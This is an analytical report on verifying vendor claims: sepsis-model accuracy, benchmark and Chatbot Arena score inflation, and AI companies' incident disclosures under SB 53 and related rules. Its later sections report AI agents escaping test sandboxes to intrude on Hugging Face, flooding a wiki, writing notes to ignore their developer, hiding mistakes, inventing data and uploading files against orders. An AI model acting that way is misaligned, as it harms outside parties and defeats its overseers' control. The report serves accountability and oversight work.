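The last test is harsh, because a doctor may order a lactate test as a precaution without really suspecting sepsis, and a warning after that test could still be useful. When Kamran and colleagues used only orders for antibiotics or fluids as the cutoff, the AUROC was 0.55. Any tool also has less data early in a patient's stay, which makes prediction harder. To account for this, the researchers built a simple model that ignored clinicians' orders. Its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, while that of Epic's tool fell from 0.62 to 0.47.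 So more than half of the drop might come from having less data, and the rest from the tool's reliance on clinicians' suspicions. Whatever the cause, the advice to a hospital is the same, because it needs a warning before its doctors act.

### Payments to hospitals, and Epic's evidence

In 2021 the health news site STAT reported that Epic also offered hospitals up to $1 million for using its algorithms and making other technical upgrades, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic pays hospitals that use its EHR algorithms, report finds*. Employees at several large health systems told STAT that the sepsis tool often missed cases and gave false alarms. Epic replied that the programme was voluntary, that the sepsis tool was free, and that a hospital could qualify with another company's sepsis model or one of its own.

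The programme still exists. Becker's Hospital Review's *87 health systems named to Epic’s 2026 Honor Roll, Gold Stars* (2026) reports grants of $755,000 to one health system and $418,000 to another for adopting Epic's recommended practices and latest features. A hospital that earns money partly by running a tool has less reason to publish a test showing that the tool doesn't work. This motive doesn't prove that anyone acted on it, and it counts in Epic's favour that the payments are public. But when hospitals are paid to adopt a tool, the number using it is poor evidence of its quality.

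Epic's main defence is that patients do better. It has cited a 22% fall in sepsis deaths at Prisma Health and a 7% fall at Yale, and after the 2024 study it cited published work in which the odds of dying from sepsis fell by 44%. Hospitals that install an alert often retrain their staff and change their procedures at the same time, so comparing deaths before and after can't show which change helped. Epic (2019) also credited its model in a story about Lee Health, a Florida system that had cut sepsis deaths by 20% "since 2015", but most of that period came before the model's general release.

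Doctors at MetroHealth, a health system in Cleveland, produced stronger evidence by running a randomised trial in the emergency department. Patients whose clinicians could see the warnings got antibiotics sooner and spent more days alive and out of hospital. This doesn't contradict the Michigan results, because an alert can speed up treatment for a patient whom staff already suspect of having sepsis, even if it would have been useless an hour earlier. A buyer should therefore ask for both an accuracy figure and a trial that measures what happens to patients.

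### What changed in version 2

In 2022 Epic released a new version of its sepsis model, which hospitals can train on their own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems. Epic had reported accuracy figures of 0.83 to 0.86 for this version, and the study found 0.82 to 0.92. The new version beat the old one at every site, and it still performed well when the researchers counted only predictions made before a clinician acted.

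| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC before the patient met the definition | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| AUROC before a clinician acted | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Alert threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |
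| Share caught if those cases count as missed | 42% | 51% | 54% | 48% |

The last row is calculated from two other figures. On Epic's advice, the researchers ignored scores from the first hour of a visit if the patient had no blood count yet, because such scores are unreliable. This excluded patients who met the definition of sepsis within that hour. Wong and colleagues disclose this, and it's reasonable not to count patients who arrive already very ill against a prediction tool. But the last row is the relevant figure for a hospital that wants to know how many of its sepsis patients will get a useful warning.

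The definition of sepsis may also favor the new version. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Epic trained the new version on the Sepsis-3 standard, which Wong and colleagues also used to test it. Their version of the standard counts a patient only if staff ordered cultures and gave antibiotics, so a case that everyone missed doesn't count against the tool.

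Most alerts are false even when the AUROC is high. If staff respond to each alert by looking for sepsis in the next 12 hours, they have to respond to between 21 and 35 alerts to find one case. Counting each patient once over a whole stay gives the more flattering figures in the table. Both methods are legitimate, but vendors should state in their brochures which one they use.

MetroHealth, which had the best results, was in the top tier of Epic's grant programme in 2026. A buyer should know this, though it is not evidence that money affected the study, which also criticises the number of false alarms. As of August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, and more than 100 organisations were still using the old one.

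### The Pieces settlement

Outsiders with patient records could at least test Epic's figures. A claim about very rare errors is harder to test. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that summarises patients' conditions for hospital staff. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000, meaning that its summaries almost never contained a serious fabrication. In September 2024 the Texas attorney general announced a settlement with the company, after an investigation found that the figures were probably inaccurate and might have misled hospitals.

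To be 95% confident that severe errors occur in fewer than one in 100,000 summaries, reviewers would have to read about 300,000 summaries without finding a severe error. At two minutes each, that would take 10,000 hours. A company could check the summaries with software instead, but the figure would then depend on how many errors the software misses. It also depends on what counts as "severe", since a company can lower its rate by classifying an invented allergy as a milder error.

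Pieces paid no penalty. It agreed that if it advertises such figures, it will either explain what they mean and how it calculated them or have an independent auditor check them. The company denied wrongdoing and maintained that its figure was accurate. No court ruled on whether it misled hospitals, so that claim remains an allegation. The settlement is most useful to buyers for the questions it suggests about how many summaries people read, who read them, and what those readers counted as severe.

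### Which hospitals test their own tools

The thresholds in Wong and colleagues' results show why a hospital needs its own test. A threshold score of 14 caught 60% of cases at Michigan, while Emory could use 37. If Michigan had copied Emory's setting, it would have missed many more patients, and it could not have learned this from the vendor's accuracy figure.

Many hospitals don't run such a test. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong et al., 2025) analysed a 2023 survey of more than 2,400 hospitals, 65% of which used predictive models. Of the hospitals that used them, 61% had checked a model's accuracy on their own patients and 44% had checked it for bias. Hospitals were more likely to have run these checks if they had high operating margins, belonged to a larger system or built their own models. The hospitals reported this themselves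 and could say yes after a brief check of one model, so the share that tested thoroughly is probably lower.

The link with margins suggests that many hospitals lack the means to run a proper test, which needs an analyst who can extract the scores with their times and a clinician who can settle doubtful cases. A small hospital may also have too few patients. With 1,500 admissions a year and sepsis in 5% of them, it would see 75 cases. If the tool caught 60% of those, the true figure could be anywhere from about 49% to 71%, so a year of careful testing would not show whether the tool misses a third of cases or half.

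But a tight budget can also create a motive to avoid testing. A manager who has promised savings from a tool may not want a test that could end the contract, and can conveniently blame a lack of staff. To find out whether the hospital lacked the means to run a test or avoided one, an auditor can ask whether anyone proposed it, who turned it down, and whether the hospital found money to evaluate other purchases that year. The auditor can also ask for unpublished results, which a hospital that couldn't afford a test won't have. Keeping a tool in use without telling clinicians about a poor result is a more serious failing than being unable to pay for a test.

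If the hospital has no results, the auditor can often run a basic test, because the hospital's records may contain the scores, orders and diagnoses. The auditor should define the illness and set the alert threshold before looking at the results, then count only the alerts that came before anyone had acted.

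## Checking a reported benchmark score

Hospitals can test a sepsis tool on their own records, but buyers of a general-purpose AI model often start from benchmark scores, many of which the developer produced. A score should be easier to check than a crash rate, because anyone with access to the model can give it the same questions. But they also need to know how the developer ran the test, and a single number on a chart leaves out most of that.

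### How a developer arrives at a score

Suppose a company tests its model on 200 maths problems. The company has to choose which version to run, what instructions to put in the prompt, whether the model may use tools, how many attempts it gets at each problem, and which answers count as correct. Each choice can raise the score without anyone making a false statement.

The company may run a version tuned for the test and sell a different one. It may spend a week improving the prompt for its own model and an afternoon on its rival's. If the model can search the web, it may find published solutions to the problems.

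The number of attempts can matter even more. A model with a 40% chance of solving any given problem scores about 40% with one attempt at each. If it gets five attempts and the company counts a problem as solved when any of them is right, the expected score is 1 − 0.6⁵, or 92%. A rival that solves 50% on its only attempt is the better model, but looks far worse on the same chart. Real gains are usually smaller, because a model will solve some problems every time and others never. Counting the best of five is fair for some users, such as a programmer whose automated tests will reject the wrong answers, but misleading for a hospital that will act on the first answer.

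In April 2025, Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, began accepting multiple-choice answers phrased as "The best answer is A", which it had previously rejected. The overall score of Meta's Llama 4 Scout model rose from 36 to 43 and that of the larger Llama 4 Maverick from 49 to 50, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), although neither model had changed. Artificial Analysis was an outside tester correcting its own rule, but a developer could make a series of defensible corrections and gain points the same way, by fixing only the scoring errors that hurt its own model.

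### How Chatbot Arena ranks models

The best-documented dispute over selective scores concerns Chatbot Arena, a public ranking that began as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2023. It was later renamed LMArena and is now called Arena. A visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one or declares a tie. Because visitors write the questions, a developer can't train a model on a fixed set of answers.

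A model's share of wins would be a poor score, since some models face stronger opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model a strength and assumes that model A beats model B with this probability:

chance that A wins = strength of A ÷ (strength of A + strength of B)

A model with strength 3 should beat one with strength 1 in 75% of votes. Arena finds the strengths that best fit all the votes and converts them to points. On the usual chess-style scale, a 20-point lead means winning about 53% of votes, a margin few users would notice. The method can rank two models that were never compared directly by using their results against shared opponents. But it assumes that the votes are an unbiased sample of how each model performs.

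Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers, and concluded in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Arena's practices favoured a few large companies. Most of them worked at Cohere, which competes with those companies, and the study grew out of Cohere's complaint that Arena was showing its model too rarely. The researchers disclosed this, and much of their evidence comes from Arena's published data.

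Their main finding was that companies could test many unreleased variants under false names, see the scores privately and publish only the one they liked. Between January and March 2025 the researchers traced 27 such variants to Meta, all in the run-up to Llama 4, and ten to Google. Reka, a small start-up, had one, and academic labs had none. Meta had another 16 on Arena's separate ranking for image tasks, for a total of 43.

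Singh and colleagues called this an unstated policy for preferred providers. Arena replied that it had published its rules on unreleased models in March 2024, that any provider could submit as many variants as capacity allowed, and that it had tested nine variants for Cohere in 2025. Cohere had submitted at least four of those for the study. Smaller developers may have had the same right but not known how much others were using it. No one has shown that Arena meant to favour anyone.

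### The best of 27 equal variants

Any score based on a limited number of votes contains some luck. The standard error is the typical size of that luck. Suppose a company has 27 variants that are all equally good, with a true level of 1,300 points, and Arena measures each with a standard error of 10. Most will score between 1,290 and 1,310, but the company publishes only the highest:

expected best score = true level + standard error × expected maximum

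The last term is the average of the largest of 27 random draws from a bell curve, which is about 2.0. The best variant should therefore score about 1,320, even though it's no better than the other 26.

| Equally good variants tested | Expected excess, standard error of 10 | Expected excess, standard error of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | 3 |
| 10 | 15 | 8 |
| 27 | 20 | 10 |
| 50 | 22 | 11 |

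Most of the gain comes from the first few variants, so collecting more votes for each one helps more than limiting the number of variants. Halving the standard error halves the excess.

Retesting the winner on new votes removes the 20-point excess. That excess came from luck in the first round, which is unlikely to recur, so the second score should average 1,300. This works only if Arena excludes the old votes. If it pools 2,000 old votes with 2,000 new ones, the expected score is 1,310, and reducing the excess to 2 points takes 18,000 new votes.

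Variants are rarely identical in practice, and a company that picks a better model deserves a better score. Suppose the true scores of the 27 variants also vary, with a standard deviation of 15 points. The best reported score would then be about 36 points above the average variant. About 25 of those points would come from the model being better and 11 from luck, so the score would fall by only about 11 points on a fresh test.

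### Experiments on the size of the effect

Singh and colleagues tested this on Arena by submitting the same Cohere model twice under different names. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Arena correctly replied that the gap was ordinary noise, since the margins of error, roughly 20 points either way, overlapped. A gap this large would appear by chance about one time in four. But the criticism still stands, because a company that can choose which copy to publish can use that noise to report a higher score.

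They also submitted two versions of a larger model, both serious candidates for release. These scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine other models in between. Part of that gap probably reflected a real difference between the two versions.

The simulation by Singh and colleagues is weaker evidence. They put the gain at about 100 points from ten variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 variants in another, but more variants can't produce a smaller gain. Arena objected that the result depends almost entirely on the spread between variants, which the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. Arena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each, shrinking to zero as new votes arrive.

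Arena's figure matches the last row of the table with a standard error of 5. However, Arena lists some models after as few as 1,000 votes, which would give a standard error of about 11 between evenly matched models. Luck therefore likely adds about 10 to 25 points to a best-of-many score at first, which is well below 100 but enough to move a model past several rivals.

### Unequal access to the questions

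Companies also receive the prompts that visitors send to their models, so companies whose models appear more often learn more about what the test contains. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models (which anyone can download) shared 29.7%. On some days a single Google or OpenAI model took part in 34% of contests, while Reka's models never exceeded 3.3%. Developers that host their own models collect every prompt sent to those models, while developers that rely on another company for hosting may have to ask Arena for a 20% sample.

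Arena complained that the study put open models at only 8.8% of the leaderboard when the true share was 40.9%. Most of the difference comes from which models count as open. The study's 8.8% covers only the 41 fully open-source models, and adding open-weight models brings its total to 38.6%.

Old prompts are useful because visitors often submit the same ones again. About 7% of the prompts Cohere received in December 2024 were repeated word for word in January. To see how much a developer could gain, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small model on different mixtures of data, then compared each with a Meta model on 500 difficult Arena prompts.

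| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on Arena-style prompts | Score on MMLU, a general knowledge test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The model became much better at Arena's kind of question and slightly worse at general knowledge. Arena pointed out that another AI model, not people, had judged the answers, and that the 500 prompts were fixed. The experiment therefore can't predict how many points a company would gain on the live ranking. It is still good evidence that a developer can raise this kind of score without making its model better in general.

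Arena had also almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, though it officially listed only 47 as retired. Removing models can distort a ranking when the prompts change. English prompts fell from over 80% of the total to nearly half by January 2025, so a model that was good at Russian but retired early would keep a score based mostly on English prompts.

### The two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

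On April 5, 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick for anyone to download. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) advertised that an "experimental chat version" had scored 1,417 on Arena's leaderboard, putting it in second place. People could not download that version. The released model ranked 32nd when Arena tested it a week later.

Arena published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's contests. The model's answers were long and heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. Arena said Meta should have made clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and promised to change its rules. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that the rules hadn't specifically forbidden customised versions, and that Meta had put the word "Experimental" in the model's name. But the label was still poor disclosure, because buyers had to work out what it meant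 and had no score for the model they were being offered.

Meta told The Verge that it experiments with many variants. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that it had been "relatively easy" for his team to tune a version that would rank near the top, and that the released model had no such tuning (quoted in Willison, 2025). The missing tuning explains Maverick's fall in rank better than luck does. Maverick fell 30 places, while Cohere's identical copies scored 17 points apart with only four models between them.

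An anonymous post, supposedly from a Meta employee who was resigning over the matter, made a more serious allegation, which readers took to mean that Meta had trained on test questions. Neowin's *Meta pushes back on Llama 4 benchmark cheating allegations* treats the post as a rumour. Ahmad Al-Dahle, then head of generative AI at Meta, said the claim was "simply not true" and that Meta "would never do that". He attributed the uneven quality users were seeing to services that had not finished setting up the model.

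Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times as he was leaving the company that the "results were fudged a little bit". He said the team had used different models for different benchmarks, and that Zuckerberg had been "really upset" and lost confidence in everyone involved. That reaction is hard to reconcile with Zuckerberg's relaxed public account. LeCun was senior, but he may not have seen the work himself. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* notes that he had recently said he'd had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models since the first Llama.

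Meta has admitted tuning a separate version for the leaderboard. The claim that it intended to mislead is still an allegation, and LeCun's remark is the strongest evidence for it. The claim that it trained on test questions is also an allegation, with much less evidence behind it.

### What Arena changed

Arena's rules, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (updated April 30, 2026), limit the leaderboard to models that the public can use. A company may launch a model on Arena up to two weeks before its public release, but it must confirm in writing that the public will get the identical model. If Arena finds a difference, it removes the score. The experimental Maverick could not have kept its place under these rules.

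The rules on private testing changed less.

| Proposal from Singh and colleagues | Arena's rules in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of private variants | Providers can still withdraw unreleased models, but tests of public models must run to the end |
| Set a public limit on private variants, such as three at a time | No fixed limit |
| Remove equal shares of proprietary and open models | No such requirement |
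| Show models in a way that reduces uncertainty fastest | Usually equal odds, with more contests for new and leading models |
| List every retired model | Yes |

If a company tested a model privately before release, Arena now marks the model's score as preliminary until enough fresh votes arrive. This is the right remedy for the luck that inflates a score chosen as the best of many, but the policy does not specify how many votes are enough or whether the old ones still count. It also does not require companies to publish how many variants they tried, so readers cannot correct for that luck in the meantime.

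### Comparing claims with independent reruns

Llama 4's other results held up better. Meta had said Maverick was comparable to DeepSeek's new V3 model on reasoning and coding. Artificial Analysis gave Maverick 50 points after the scoring correction and DeepSeek 53, close enough to make the claim reasonable. It also placed Scout above Mistral Small 3.1, as Meta had. Meta's claim that Maverick beat GPT-4o had less support, since the two scored almost the same on the index.

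The research group Epoch AI also found a real improvement. On a set of hard maths problems, Maverick scored 73%, against 50% for a model Meta had released in July 2024. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* ranks it 15th of the 101 models the group was tracking when it was released. An analyst who rejected all of Meta's figures because of the Arena score would have underrated the model. An outside test likewise supported the accuracy figures for the second version of Epic's sepsis tool.

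The biggest disagreement was about long documents. Meta advertised that Scout could take in 10 million tokens (pieces of words) at once, and supported this partly with tests in which the model had to find an item planted in a long text. Fiction.live, a site for interactive stories, tested whether models could follow a plot and keep track of what each character knew. With 120,000 tokens of text, Scout answered 15.6% of the questions correctly, Maverick 28.1%, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 90.6%. Both sets of results can be accurate, but a law firm choosing a model to read contracts needs a test like Fiction.live's, and Meta had published only easier ones.

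While a third model, Behemoth, was still in training, Meta announced that it beat three named rivals on "several" science and maths benchmarks. Outsiders could not rerun the tests, and readers cannot tell from "several" how many benchmarks Behemoth lost. An independent survey, *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), recommends reading such marketing claims separately from the benchmark tables in Meta's technical documentation.

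When a rerun gives a lower score than the one reported, the analyst should first check that both runs used the same model version, prompt, tools and number of attempts. If the gap remains, the model may have seen the test questions in training. The analyst can test this by writing new questions of the same difficulty. If the model gets 80% on the old set and 62% on the new one, while rival models each score about the same on both, it has probably learned some of the old answers. This doesn't prove that the developer trained on them deliberately, because benchmark questions spread across the web and a developer can collect them by accident.

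Keeping the questions secret prevents much of this, but it stops outsiders from checking whether the questions are good. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) lists Arena among the evaluators that hide part of their process and warns that models can overfit to the formats and subjects popular there.

### Missing and late safety results

Developers have less commercial reason to publish safety scores than capability scores, and they can publish safety scores in forms that are hard to use. In its Llama 4 announcement, Meta wrote that the model gave answers with a strong political lean half as often as its predecessor and about as often as xAI's Grok, but it didn't give the rate or the questions. It also described an automated system for attacking its own models but reported no results. Launch announcements usually contain little detail, so these gaps are weak evidence that Meta wanted to hide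 bad results.

A company can also publish safety results after buyers have started using the model. An analyst should record the date of each result alongside the release date, and check whether any test reported for the last model is missing for the new one. The company may have dropped the test because it had become too easy to be useful, or it may have run the test and left out a bad result. If it ran the test, it should be able to produce the result.

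Outside rankings can partly fill the gap. In October 2026, Arena added a ranking that covers whether models take unrequested actions, misattribute facts or falsely claim to have finished a task, according to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), a Chinese news report on the company's latest funding. In the report, Arena argued that fixed tests stop working once a model detects that it is being tested. Arena bases its rankings on ordinary use, which should help with that problem, but users can report only the faults they notice.

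### What a score report must state

Investors, buyers, safety teams and regulators use these scores for different purposes. Willison wrote in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* that, by the time of the dispute over private testing, billions of dollars of investment depended partly on Arena's rankings. Business buyers increasingly want to know which model suits their own work, and Arena sells detailed evaluations to them and to the labs it ranks. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, put Arena's annualised revenue from that service at $100 million.

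Safety teams and regulators also need to watch for scores that are shaded downward. When a test measures whether a model could help someone build a weapon, a developer that wants to release the model benefits from a low score. It can get one without falsifying any results by allowing the model a single attempt, withholding tools or putting little effort into the prompt. Reporting the worst of 27 runs on such a test makes the model look safer, just as reporting the best of 27 on a coding benchmark makes it look more capable.

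A reader of either kind of result can check it only if the report states:

1. The exact model version, and whether customers can use that same version.
2. The benchmark's version, and any questions the developer left out.
3. The prompt, the tools, and the limits on time and computing power, for rivals as well as for the developer's own model.
4. The number of attempts at each question, and how the developer combined them.
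5. The scoring rule, and who or what applied it.
6. The number of variants and full runs tested, with all their scores.
7. The margin of error, and whether the published score comes from a fresh test.
8. Any overlap the developer found between the test questions and its training data.
9. The date of the test, who ran it and who paid for it.

A capable outsider can recover some of the missing information about a benchmark score by rerunning the benchmark, but this won't reveal the results of unpublished runs. A buyer can ask the developer to write the score into the contract, or treat the published score as unverified and pay for one new test of the model it will receive.

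## Checking what AI companies report about their own models' incidents

Nobody outside an AI company can rerun an incident that happened inside it the way a buyer can rerun a benchmark. The operator, meaning the company that trains a model, tests it or uses it for its own work, often holds the only evidence. When a model misbehaves during an internal test, the only record may be a log file, and someone at the company has to open it and notice the problem.

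### What developers must report

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. There are four kinds:

1. Someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) without permission, and a person dies or suffers an injury.
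2. A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm. Catastrophic means that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or suffers an injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such behaviour don't count.

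In California, developers generally have 15 days to report an incident, but only 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, largely follows California's definition but shortens the deadline.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Their deadline for reporting an incident depends on the kind of harm.

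| | Reports go to | Deadline | Events outside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | Most incidents that injure nobody, including near misses |
| New York, RAISE Act | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Largely the same as in California |
| EU code of practice | The EU's AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | Unwanted behaviour that causes neither a serious breach nor serious harm |

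AI companies have much narrower duties to report incidents than robotaxi firms do. A robotaxi firm has to tell NHTSA about a broken $50 fence slat, while an AI company may not have to tell California that its model broke into another firm's servers.

All three deadlines start when the company learns of an incident, not when it happens. A developer that never examines its logs therefore never triggers a deadline, much like a carmaker that receives no crash signals from its cars. California also exempts the reports from its public-records law and will publish only an anonymised summary each year, starting in 2027. Therefore, if a company has announced no incidents, outsiders can't tell whether it has reported any to the state.

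### The Hugging Face intrusion

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed an intrusion. The intruders were OpenAI's models, which had escaped from the isolated computers where OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the security alert that led to the company's investigation to July 19, three days after Hugging Face's disclosure. OpenAI staff connected the alert to the intrusion on July 20, and the company went public the next day.

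OpenAI acted quickly once it made the connection, but it had missed earlier signs. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent (a model working through a task on its own) using the internet without permission and exchanging messages on an improvised board. The agents also caused an outage in early July, but the people who dealt with it didn't know about the board or understand its significance. They repaired the system, and testing resumed. About eight weeks passed between the team's first observation and the public announcement. OpenAI concedes that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response".

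Nothing in this account suggests that anyone hid the intrusion, but OpenAI wrote the account. OpenAI disclosed the intrusion promptly, on July 21, but this is only weak evidence of candour because Hugging Face had already announced the attack and might have traced it to OpenAI.

*OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports, citing Politico, that the intrusion fell outside California's disclosure rules. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days, and those didn't trigger the law either. A lawyer might argue that models that evade their developer's controls come close to the law's fourth kind of incident, but would still have to show deception and a greater risk of catastrophe.

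The EU code fits better because it covers serious cybersecurity breaches. If it applied, OpenAI's five-day deadline was July 25. But it isn't clear that it did, because the code was written for models on the European market, and the model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI had never released.

In August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53, which it had lobbied against a year earlier, to models still in training or testing. One expert told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the change might also hold back competitors with less money for security. OpenAI's proposed wording is narrow and would cover only behaviour that could get past another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. That describes the Hugging Face intrusion well, but not another incident that OpenAI had yet to make public.

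### The wiki incident

On September 4, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported that AI agents had written roughly 17,000 posts on DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers. The site had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. The researchers rebuilt deleted pages from the wiki's edit history, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). OpenAI confirmed its role the next day and acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode. Reuters reported that OpenAI's leaders had known about it for weeks (Constantin, *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, 2026).

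OpenAI's explanation was that no clear reporting standard existed. In a post quoted by Gizmodo, the company wrote that it was "past time for us to define standards" for sharing misalignment incidents, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions. OpenAI said it was working on a framework and talking to dozens of regulators.

OpenAI is right that the rules have a gap. Filling a dormant wiki with posts injures nobody, and Constantin points out that it doesn't fit cleanly into the EU code's categories. Even Tyler Johnston, an OpenAI critic who founded the watchdog the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the US transparency laws passed so far wouldn't cover these events.

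But the lack of a standard explains only why OpenAI didn't have to publish. It had disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion in July without a standard requiring it to, though only after the victim had noticed the intrusion. OpenAI may have thought the wiki posts too trivial to announce, or may have wanted to finish investigating first. It has admitted that it didn't disclose the incident, but no one has proven that it intended to mislead.

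### Six more incidents

On September 16, OpenAI disclosed six more incidents, which Fried and Sabin (2026) describe in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*. Outsiders might have discovered some of them, as they discovered the wiki posts, but probably not all.

| What the models did | Likely traces outside OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Wrote notes telling themselves to ignore the developer's messages (27 notes found) | None |
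| Tried to hide mistakes and invented missing data during training | None |
| Exchanged answers through an internal OpenAI system | None |
| Searched public code for exposed access keys, then made up earnings figures | Perhaps, in other companies' logs |
| Uploaded data and an image to public file-hosting sites without asking the user | Yes |
| Uploaded a workbook to public sites despite orders to use only local files | Yes |

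The earliest incident happened in October 2025, about eleven months before the announcement. To work out how much of that time was delay, an analyst would need the date an employee first noticed each incident, which is also missing from many of Tesla's late crash reports.

OpenAI announced a reporting procedure on the same day. Any employee can flag a suspected incident, and safety and alignment teams assign it to one of three tracks. OpenAI promises to publish within six business days if a case is ready for disclosure and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Larger investigations take longer, and security or legal obligations can delay the details of any case. Kai Chen, a research lead at OpenAI, told Fried and Sabin that the company was acting voluntarily because the industry had no framework with explicit disclosure standards.

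The deadlines are short, but an analyst can't judge them without knowing when they start to run. If they start when the reviewers choose a track, a case can wait for weeks beforehand without missing a deadline. The slowest track is generally for complex cases involving third parties, which could have included both the Hugging Face intrusion and the wiki incident. An employee who wants an incident published and is overruled can appeal to senior leaders, but that would have helped little with the wiki incident if, as Reuters reported, those leaders already knew about it.

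### The complaint that OpenAI broke SB 53

The Midas Project alleges that OpenAI has broken SB 53 at least three times, but its complaint is about unpublished risk assessments, not unreported incidents. The law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. OpenAI published its framework in May 2026. Forlini (2026) explains in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that the company committed to assessing each new model for the risk of cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and to giving each risk a tier from one to three.

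OpenAI has since released several models, including GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September, without publishing any tiers. It did assess them under an older internal policy, the Preparedness Framework, and gave Astra the highest rating for cyber risk. The July escape had made the danger of loss of control hard to ignore, but that policy has no category for it, according to the Midas Project.

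OpenAI told Fortune that it was "confident" it complied. It said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach, and that the newer document explained how its practices correspond to particular legal requirements. OpenAI didn't say whether it had assigned the tiers and kept them private, or never assigned them. Keeping them private would be a failure to publish, while never assigning them would mean that OpenAI had skipped an assessment it promised to make. An investigator could find out which happened by asking for the dated assessments.

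A watchdog has alleged the breach, but no court or regulator has ruled on it so far, and intent is unproven. Anyone can confirm in the documents OpenAI publishes with each model that the tiers are missing, but the legal argument depends on whether another assessment can take their place.

### How Anthropic described its own acceleration

AI companies also report on risks that have not yet caused an incident. One is that AI will speed up AI research so much that outsiders can't keep up. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes the threshold for this risk in Anthropic's safety policy. Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects its models to improve at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the work, and if the speed-up is plausibly due to AI rather than, for example, more computing power. A company just below such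 a threshold has a reason to stress that it hasn't reached it.

In August 2026, Anthropic published a risk report covering its models up to July 15. The company told the public that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Anthropic let METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, read a private version with more detail.

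*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR used the private figures to calculate a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's main measures, and argued that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

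The public statement matched Anthropic's best estimate, so it wasn't false. But a reader who saw only "not yet" could have assumed a figure of 1.4, and would not have learned that the company thought it might already have passed two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

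This amounts to shading by omission, though it is unproven whether Anthropic intended it. In its favour, Anthropic gave the fuller wording to an outside reviewer who was free to criticise the difference. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for Anthropic's safety policy, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research.

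In early November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10, the company said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the project, had already concluded from METR's findings that Anthropic had crossed it.

### What METR saw and could not publish

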